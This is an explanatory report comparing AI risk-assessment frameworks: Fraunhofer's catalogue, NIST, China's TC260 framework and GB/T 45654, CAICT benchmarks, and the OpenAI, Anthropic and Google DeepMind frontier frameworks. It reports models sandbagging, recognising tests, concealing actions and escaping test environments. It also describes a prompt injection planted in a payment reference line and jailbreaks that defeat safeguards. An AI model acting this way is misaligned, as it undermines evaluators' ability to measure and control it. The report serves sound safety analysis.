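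The catalogue's six dimensions are fairness, transparency, reliability, data protection, safety and security, and how much autonomy people and the system each have. Each dimension contains two to five risk areas. Reliability, for example, covers performance on ordinary inputs, robustness to corrupted or manipulated ones, detection of inputs the system was not meant to handle, accurate estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time.

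An assessor examines the whole application in its setting, not just the model. For the bank's chatbot, that includes the code that passes payment records to the model and the code that carries out transfers. The developer works down from broad qualities to risks, objectives and criteria, then works back up, using measures and test results to argue that the system meets the criteria for each risk area, then for each dimension and finally for the whole application.

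### A loan model from start to verdict

Suppose the bank also uses a learned model to decide who gets a small loan, and asks an outside assessor to apply the catalogue. The example below follows the fairness dimension. Its steps come from the catalogue, but the bank's choices and all the numbers are invented.

**Protection requirement.** The bank rates the damage that unfairness could do as low, medium or high. It chooses high because unfair refusals can prevent people from getting a home or a business. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension, which saves work on, for example, a model that inspects car parts. Reliability can never be rated low, because if wrong outputs didn't matter, a random number generator could replace the model.

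**Risk areas, risks and objectives.** Fairness has two risk areas. One covers discrimination that a model learns during development, and the other, "control of dynamics", covers unfairness that develops later as conditions change. The bank finds that recent immigrants make up little of its training data. Fraunhofer's researchers name such underrepresentation as a typical cause of worse results for a group. The bank's objective is to give recent immigrants who would repay a loan nearly the same chance of getting one as established residents who would.

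**Criteria.** The bank must turn this objective into a criterion that an assessor can check, preferably a numerical one, and justify its choice. It decides that, among people who would repay, approval rates for the two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points. The catalogue lists accepted measures of fairness but does not specify this limit.

**Measures.** The first model fails, so the bank adds rent payment records to its data, which give it more information about people with short credit histories, and retrains the model. Results for established residents stay the same.

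| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Established residents | Newcomers, first model | Newcomers, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 720 (90%) | 450 (75%) | 522 (87%) |
| Would default and get a loan | 40 | 80 | 88 |
| All who get a loan | 760 (76%) | 530 (53%) | 610 (61%) |

The gap among people who would repay has shrunk from 15 points to 3. The bank files a test report with these figures and a description of the test data. It also documents the change to the training data and explains why it should help. For control of dynamics, the bank describes how staff will repeat the test every quarter and retrain the model if the gap exceeds 5 points. The catalogue sorts measures by whether they affect the data, the AI component, the software around it or its operation. It also assigns codes to criteria and measures, such as FN-R-CD-CR-01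 for the first criterion on changes in fairness, so that an assessor can follow the argument from one document to the next.

**Overall assessment of each risk area.** The assessor now compares the evidence with the criteria and records any discrepancies, which do not automatically fail the system. Here there are two. First, the test used so few cases that the measured gap of 3 points has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way (at 95 percent confidence), so the true gap could exceed 6. The bank would need roughly three times as many cases to show that the gap is under 5. Second, the bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so its test data contain little information about the newcomers it refused in the past, who are the most likely to have suffered from unfairness.

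In the summary of the dimension, the assessor gathers these gaps and weighs the remaining risk against the protection requirement. Because the bank rated fairness high, the assessor should be reluctant to overlook the gaps.

**Assessment across dimensions.** Finally, the assessor considers whether progress in one dimension has caused problems in another. The rent records made the model fairer, but the bank now holds more personal data, which matters for data protection. Fairness can also conflict with reliability. Even a perfect model, which approved exactly the people who would repay, would approve 80 percent of established residents and 60 percent of newcomers. The bank's model still approves 76 percent of established residents and 61 percent of newcomers. To bring the newcomers' rate within 5 points of 76 percent, the bank would have to lend to at least 110 newcomers who would default.

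Under the catalogue, an assessor may accept a gap within reasonable limits if the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable. The difference in overall approval rates could qualify, but the shortage of test cases could not, because the bank can fix it. A careful assessor would withhold a positive verdict until the bank had tested more people. The catalogue doesn't define "reasonable limits", however, and a more lenient assessor might accept the shortage for refused applicants, since better data on them would be slow and expensive to collect.

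### The case for leaving limits open

The main advantage of this approach is that it suits many different applications. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, notes that NIST's framework applies to any sector, including automotive, healthcare and banking, because it defines a process and not a fixed set of controls. Fraunhofer's researchers likewise left out minimum scores because a number that suits one application would be too low or too high for another. For example, nobody could have derived the limits the chatbot needs on leaked balances and unauthorised transfers from the loan model's limit on unequal approval rates.

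An open process is also easier to adapt to new technology. When chatbots spread, NIST could add a profile for generative AI and keep the four functions, whereas a list of tests for image classifiers would have needed replacing.

Finally, sector specialists can add detail that general frameworks lack. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI (which the agency must now call "Super Intelligence"). OCC (2026) covers lending, payments and customer service, so it would apply to both of the bank's systems. It has sections on outside suppliers, testing and independent challenge, with illustrative risk tiers. A bank that sets itself lax limits may then have to defend them to an examiner.

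### Good process, dangerous product

Critics object that an organisation can follow every step and still release a dangerous system. The bank could have governed, mapped, measured and managed its chatbot and still missed the reference line and lost its customers' money. Fraunhofer's researchers warn that their list of risks is not exhaustive and that developers must look for others. They also limit the safety and security dimension to risks specific to AI, and leave out risks that exist even when an application works without error, such as a faked voice used for telephone fraud.

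Defenders can reply that pass marks would not have protected the bank either. Its chatbot passed every test in the plan, and requiring higher scores on the same tests would not have revealed the attack. A process that requires staff to describe everything the system reads at least gives them a chance to notice the vulnerability. The catalogue's safety and security dimension includes a risk area for attackers who manipulate an application by falsifying its data, which should prompt an assessor to ask who can write to the payment records.

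They can also reply that these frameworks were never meant to license AI systems. NIST's framework is a voluntary resource, and regulators and lawmakers decide what may go on sale. Fraunhofer's researchers designed their documentation partly to serve as evidence in the conformity assessments that EU law requires for high-risk systems.

The defenders are right that numbers alone would not solve the problem, but they do not say who can stop a release. An organisation that uses NIST's framework sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them, even though it may profit from the release. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that a company has a procedure for deciding which risks to accept, but the company can follow that procedure and still accept a large risk.

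The Fraunhofer catalogue does better because an independent expert can reject a weak justification, or run new tests instead of relying on the developer's. But a system can still get a positive result before it goes into operation, based on processes that are documented but not yet in use. An assessor who examines the system later should check that these processes work. For the loan model, that means finding out whether anyone has run the quarterly test.

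The argument from context is also stronger for some harms than for others. Acceptable translation quality differs between a social media post and a medical letter. But if a chatbot gives workable instructions for making a nerve agent, it hardly matters whether a bank or a school deployed the chatbot. Weapons information is among the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile. For such risks, a common limit would make more sense than letting each organisation choose its own.

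## Frameworks that pair a list of risks with pass marks

China sets common limits for chatbots and other generative AI services that companies offer to the public, though these limits mostly concern political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content rather than weapons. Since 2023, its regulators and standards bodies have listed AI risks with countermeasures and set measurable tests for companies to pass before a public launch. The widest list is in a voluntary framework that TC260 revises every year. The pass marks are in a separate national standard with a narrower list, so a risk can appear in the framework without a pass mark.

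### Twenty-six risks and their countermeasures

Version 1.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260 published in September 2024, lists 26 risks in two classes of 13. Inherent risks arise from the technology's models and algorithms, its data, and the software, hardware and supply chains behind it, as when the bank's chatbot invents an overdraft fee. Application risks arise from how people use the technology, as when a fraudster uses a different chatbot to write phishing emails to the bank's customers. TC260 sorts application risks by whether the harm occurs in cyberspace, in the real world, in what people believe, or in ethics and social order.

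The list shows how broad *anquan* is. One inherent risk is that other countries will use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This could put a Chinese AI company out of business without making its chatbot more likely to misstate a fee.

TC260 assigns a group of technical countermeasures to each group of risks rather than to each risk, so the coverage is uneven. The four data risks have six measures, such as filtering out false or biased data. The six risks from models and algorithms, which range from bias to adversarial attack, share only two: developers should make their systems easier to explain and follow secure development standards.

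The five cyberspace risks also share two measures, protecting a running model from tampering and keeping it from unlawfully revealing sensitive data. One of the five risks is that criminals use AI to plan cyberattacks, which neither measure would stop. A measure in the next group, removing features that people might abuse, could help. Under the Common Criteria, TC260 would have had to argue explicitly that its measures were enough for each threat, which would have made the gap hard to miss.

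TC260's list included severe harms from the start. TC260 warned that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposed keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets and making it easier to trace how people use a system. It also warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. It placed this risk under ethics, where the closest countermeasure is emergency controls for AI in key sectors. TC260 also suggested registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but didn't specify the level.

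### Derivative risks, grades and agents

Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a third class, derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes these as broader effects of large-scale use on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education. TC260 also rewrote its safety guidelines to follow a system from development to everyday use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures in the guidelines alone. For example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and companies should check outside tools for weaknesses before connecting them.

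The other main addition was a scheme for grading risks. An assessor considers what the application is for, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it, then assigns one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. Higher levels come with stronger safeguards. The bank's first chatbot, which only explained fees and listed payments, should get a lower level than the version that can move money, and the same chatbot should be graded higher if it has ten million users than if it has ten thousand.

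*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the grading scheme as rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects each sector's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks.

Sheehan and Singer also describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product that other companies build from it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The countermeasure is only that "the assessment of security flaws propagation" from these models "should be strengthened". A list can therefore pair every risk with a countermeasure and still give a developer very little to do. TC260 was more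 specific about loss of control, proposing circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released a third version on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes but gives much more space to robots and other AI with a physical body, and to agents, which are AI systems that plan tasks and use software tools by themselves. It divides the risks of agents into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, attacks through the tools agents call, and corrupted or stolen memories.

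One risk in the third group is contaminated data in a tool's reply, such as the hostile reference line in the bank's payment records. Bank staff who worked through this version would have had a good chance of finding the threat. Version 1.0 mentioned attackers who mislead a model with specially designed inputs, but a reader could easily have taken that to mean what people type into the chat window.

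Version 3.0 also covers behaviour that could make tests misleading. This matters because a pass mark is only useful if the system behaves in use roughly as it did in the test. TC260 cites reports of models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some models broke out of isolated test environments to improve their scores and entered real systems. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

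In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 of the voluntary framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. A company that ignores it might later face the same requirements in a standard or regulation.

### The pass marks for generative AI services

The pass marks are in GB/T 45654, the national standard that the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025. It took effect that November. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups, and a company must write a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

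| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Prejudice about ethnicity, belief, region, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
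| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical or financial information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers too poor to help | 20 |

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a website or supplier, the company samples it, and must not use the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples the data again after collection, then filters all of it. Assessors then inspect at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They also use software to check at least 10 percent of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.

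The company builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month. The first covers all 31 risks. The second contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The third contains questions that the model should answer, even though they touch on sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", or on gender and health. Assessors draw random samples from each bank.

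| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 | 1,000 for people to grade and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable by each method |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Because there are two refusal tests, a company can't pass by making its chatbot silent about politics. A model that refused every question would do very well on the second bank but fail the third. The chatbot has to answer most of the political questions in the third bank while avoiding anything that the standard classes as harmful to the national image or an incitement to subversion. In practice, the developer has to train the model to give politically acceptable answers.

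The 90 percent requirement is in the main text, but the two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so they are closer to guidance.

### What 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 show

Suppose people grade 1,000 answers from a model and accept 900 of them. The score is 90 percent, exactly the pass mark. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.9 points either way, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 88 to 92 percent. The model's true rate could easily be below the pass mark.

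A model whose true rate is 89 percent has about a 17 percent chance of passing this test, and one whose true rate is 91 percent has about a 12 percent chance of failing it. A model would need about 918 acceptable answers for the whole interval to lie above 90 percent, but the standard doesn't require that margin. If the company behind the 89 percent model could run the test five times, with new questions each time, and report only the best score, the model's chance of passing would rise to about 60 percent.

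The refusal tests are less precise because their samples are smaller. A model that refuses 285 of 300 questions scores 95 percent, but the confidence interval runs from about 92 to 97 percent.

These intervals account only for chance in which questions are sampled, not for a poor set of questions. The company writes its own question banks and its own rules for judging answers, so it can make the test easier and still meet the numerical requirements. Two companies that both report 93 percent may have passed tests of very different difficulty. The standard also specifies how many questions each bank must contain and which risks the banks must cover, but not how hard a tester must try to get round the model's refusals.

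An overall score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 20 about invading people's privacy, and about ten of these would appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model could get all ten wrong and lose only one percentage point. All failures also count equally, so a mildly insulting remark about people from another province lowers a model's score as much as advice that endangers someone's life.

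In other respects, the score makes a service look worse than it is. The pass mark applies to the model's output before filtering. If 10 percent of a model's test answers are unacceptable and the filters catch four-fifths of them, only 2 percent of the answers would reach a user who asked the same questions. The test also uses questions that most of a bank's customers would never ask.

Suppose the bank operates in China and has its chatbot assessed against the standard. A passing score of 90 percent would be fairly good evidence that the chatbot rarely produces the listed kinds of content in answer to the bank's own test questions, but it would not show that the chatbot states fees correctly. The standard counts answers that are "grossly inconsistent" with science or mainstream opinion as a risk in financial services, but an overdraft fee that is wrong by a few yuan would be unlikely to qualify.

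A pass would also reveal little about whether the chatbot would follow a malicious instruction in a payment's reference line, the attack that cost the customer money. The standard has numerical tests for content. It also requires companies to monitor inputs for injection attacks, but its reference method for checking this is to review documents. Assessors look for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting malicious inputs and logs that show both in use. They don't have to test the chatbot with such a payment.

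### How the standard supports filing

Although the standard is only recommended, the services it mainly covers already face binding rules. Since August 2023, providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The standard gives companies a method for that assessment and officials a common basis for judging it, so its recommended pass rates have more practical force than their legal status suggests.

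After launch, a company should monitor the service, deal with complaints and reassess its model after every important update. Every week, it should also add to its list of sensitive keywords, which should contain at least 10,000 entries. The reassessments partly answer the objection that a certificate covers only one version of a model, but the company does them itself and decides which updates are important.

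Officials want outsiders to do more of the checking. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on what is new in version 3.0, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system where companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This would reduce companies' incentive to write easy questions, especially if regulators used questions the companies had never seen.

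The same report quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, who considers the current tests incomplete and sees an urgent need for regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. The standard mentions most of these subjects, so the weakness Wang describes is mainly in testing rather than in the list of risks. CSET notes that the standard's stricter measures may also be hard to enforce, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

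### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT publishes its tests as the AI Safety Benchmark, which now covers more than unlawful content. In November 2025, CAICT released results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises the design and findings.

CAICT tested models on three kinds of task: writing a program from a description in words (text-to-code), rewriting an existing program (code-to-code) and producing text about a program (code-to-text). It looked for both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. It gave each model an overall risk rating instead of a pass or fail. One model was rated "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high.

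The text-to-code results were the most worrying. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced techniques to get round the models' safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. In code-to-code tasks, they resisted malicious requests 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT also found errors in the code-to-text tasks but judged these tasks less open to misuse.

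These refusal rates are far below the 95 percent in the national standard, but the two tests cover different requests. The standard's refusal bank must cover political and discriminatory content, but its 17 risks do not explicitly include malware. Malware might count as "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could meet the minimum for that category with 20 questions about something else. A coding model could therefore pass the standard's refusal test and still write attack code for a beginner. CAICT's testers also tried to defeat the safeguards, which lowers refusal rates but better shows what a determined person could obtain.

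CAICT's results can help a company choose a model, but someone still has to decide whether a rating such as "medium" is good enough for the intended use. The bank might accept a model that sometimes writes malware on request if the model were only for its programmers, because it trusts its staff. If the same model were used in a public service, anyone could make the request.

China is also building more places to test AI. Beijing Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) reports that a centre opened in the city's Mentougou district in March 2026 to test data and AI systems, assess risks and develop standards. At the opening, an industry ministry laboratory called for research on checking the authenticity of digital content and on medical AI models that comply with the rules. Sheehan and Singer argued in October 2025 that China would need a highly effective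 evaluation system to make advanced AI safer without heavy regulation. They judged that its system for evaluating severe risks was behind that of the United States.

### The case for a pass mark

A company that uses the Chinese standard knows before launch how many questions to write, how many answers to grade and what score it needs. It doesn't have to guess what an assessor will consider a "reasonable limit", as it might with the Fraunhofer catalogue. For the risks that have a pass mark, it also can't set itself an easy target, as it could with NIST's framework.

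The tests also take little labour. People have to grade 1,000 answers for acceptable content and 600 for refusals. If each answer takes three minutes, the grading takes 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person. A regulator could spare the staff to repeat the test on a new sample. Checking whether a company's managers had thought carefully about risk would be much harder.

A shared numerical measure also makes disputes easier to settle. If a company reports that its system scored 93 percent and a regulator finds that it scores 84 percent on the regulator's own questions, they can compare the questions and grading rules to find out why the scores differ. They would have less to compare if they disagreed about whether the system was "trustworthy".

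Fixed pass marks tend to become outdated, but Chinese standards bodies revise their documents quickly. TC260 has published three versions of its framework in three years. Four months after releasing version 1.0, it published a plan of the standards needed to implement that version, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States will with NIST's.

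### Content control and severe harm

The standard's numbers mostly measure how well a company controls content. More than half of its 31 risks concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and these are the only risks that the refusal bank must cover. No item on the list names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model that would help someone make a nerve agent could pass if it handled the other questions well. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, whereas foreign ones put more emphasis on malicious intentions and severe risks from advanced models.

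This emphasis reflects political priorities. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect that to change. Even so, parts of the standard, such as the questions about privacy, defamation and dangers to health, would be uncontroversial in most countries.

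Supporters of the Chinese approach can point out that TC260 has widened its list of risks since 2024. Version 2.0 discusses weapons knowledge in more depth, and a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. Version 3.0 adds agents that attack computer systems on their own initiative and models that deceive their testers. Outside these documents, Chinese researchers and companies are also working on severe risks, for example in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and voluntary company commitments.

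The wider list shows that Chinese experts take severe harm seriously, but TC260 added these risks to a voluntary framework, which gives countermeasures for them but no pass marks. The standard's numerical tests still apply to the narrower 2025 list. CAICT's work on coding models shows that testers can measure at least one severe risk, so a future standard could include it.

Averages suit some harms better than others, so adding weapons questions to the existing bank would not be enough. If a chatbot makes a prejudiced remark in one answer out of 20, lowering that rate reduces the total harm. But an attacker may need only one complete set of instructions for a nerve agent. Suppose a model refuses such requests 95 percent of the time, which would meet the standard's mark. If each rewording has an independent chance of success, someone who asks 14 times has a better than even chance of getting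 an answer. For this kind of risk, a regulator would need to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand a persistent attacker.

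## Frameworks that start from dangerous capabilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus their safety frameworks on a few catastrophic risks and base the strength of safeguards on what a model can do. For example, how often a model refuses to write instructions for a nerve agent hardly matters if it can't write working ones, but if it can, a refusal rate of 95 percent is too low.

One reason is that people can't learn to prevent catastrophes by trial and error. The bank can refund the customer who lost money to the hostile reference line and then fix its chatbot, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Another is that strong safeguards delay releases and block honest users, such as biology students, so a company has good reason to reserve them for the models that need them.

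OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies only to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a risk if the model could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure the relevant ability, nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

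Requiring risks to be measurable can exclude serious dangers as well as trivial ones. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons and made them a subject for research instead, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons.

### From threat model to decision

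The three companies use different terms, but their frameworks follow roughly the same sequence.

1. *Threat model*: staff describe how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, or how the model could cause one itself.
2. *Capability threshold*: they decide what level of ability would make that outcome meaningfully more likely.
3. *Evaluation*: testers try to find out whether the model has reached that level.
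4. *Required safeguards*: if it has, or might have, the company strengthens its protections against misuse, theft of the model and harmful actions by the model itself.
5. *Decision*: senior staff judge whether the protections are good enough to release the model or go on training it.

Capability testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get out of a model, whereas testers under China's national standard for generative AI check what a model says in response to questions. This requires elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers should also retrain it as an attacker might.

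Elicitation can fail to reveal everything a model can do. Testers may give the model poor tools, or an outsider may find a better method soon afterwards, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI either finds a test method that overcomes the sandbagging or assumes a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities.

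Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest a threshold may be near. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the results and can order a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory trial with human participants or an assessment by outside experts.

### A biological weapons threshold, step by step

The example below follows OpenAI's framework for biological weapons. The laboratory trial and all the numbers are invented.

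The threat model is a small group with some scientific training that wants to make and release a known pathogen. The group can find published papers but lacks the practical skill to make the procedures work.

**Threshold.** A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" excludes help they could have got anyway, so a model that only repeats a textbook stays below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for models that significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

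**Evaluation.** OpenAI's automated tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. In a hypothetical case, a new model scores above the warning level, and the Safety Advisory Group orders a trial in which 80 novices attempt a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Forty use the model, and the other 40 use only tools available in 2021. Ten people succeed with the model and four without it.

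The model appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 10 to 25 percent. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.083,

which gives a margin of about 16 points either way at 95 percent confidence. The true effect could be anything from nothing to about 31 points. To narrow the margin to 5 points, OpenAI would need more than ten times as many people.

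A drug company could not use this result to claim that its drug worked. An AI developer has to show that its model is not dangerous, because the mistake to avoid is releasing a dangerous one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI did so for biology with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Anthropic had applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 on the same grounds in May 2025.

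**Safeguards.** OpenAI can try to show that the model refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitoring catches misusers before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. These defences work better together. Suppose an attacker needs one useful answer at each of the five stages. Each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, and each failure carries a 10 percent chance that OpenAI closes the account. The chance of getting one answer before losing the account is

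0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17,

and the chance of getting all five is 0.17⁵, or about 1 in 7,000. Without the account closures, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. But the calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that the attacker can't open new accounts. A universal jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards every time, would make all five answers easy to get.

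OpenAI staff list the possible routes to harm, the evidence for each safeguard and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose changes, such as limiting advanced biology to vetted laboratories. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

So the process begins with a judgement about what help is "meaningful" and ends with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI gives no number for either.

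Both companies also have a higher biological threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole process without people when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's higher threshold covers a model that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the few hundred or so leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those for its lower threshold, across a wider range of uses.

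### Three company frameworks in late 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | Version 2, April 2025; revision announced | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
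| What a threshold triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Planned company measures, with a published analysis of the remaining risk | Further safeguards, and a safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |

Misalignment, in the table's last column, means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic covers it through its sabotage threshold. That threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and skill to make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by tampering with how a company trains its next model. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the only area where OpenAI has declared a model Critical.

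The two companies also measure automated AI research differently. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, for growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

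**OpenAI** loosened parts of its framework in April 2025. It dropped persuasion as a tracked risk and chose to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

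Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier version of the framework rated risk after safeguards were applied, while the current one rates capability before they are applied. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a more basic criticism, arguing that the document was not much of a commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

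Anthropic made the biggest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, the industry list calls for security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

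Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic does promise to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the remaining danger and why the benefits justify it. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

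Anthropic must get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise it needs one only when a report covers models that have reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, describes the new reports as valuable but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

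**Google DeepMind** has mostly added detail to its framework, which is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In September 2025, it said its assessments would include an explicit decision about whether the risk was acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and raised a security requirement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, welcomes both changes but calls the new section on governance thin. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before broad release. Outsiders therefore depend on that body's judgement.

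### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

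OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level none of its earlier models had reached.

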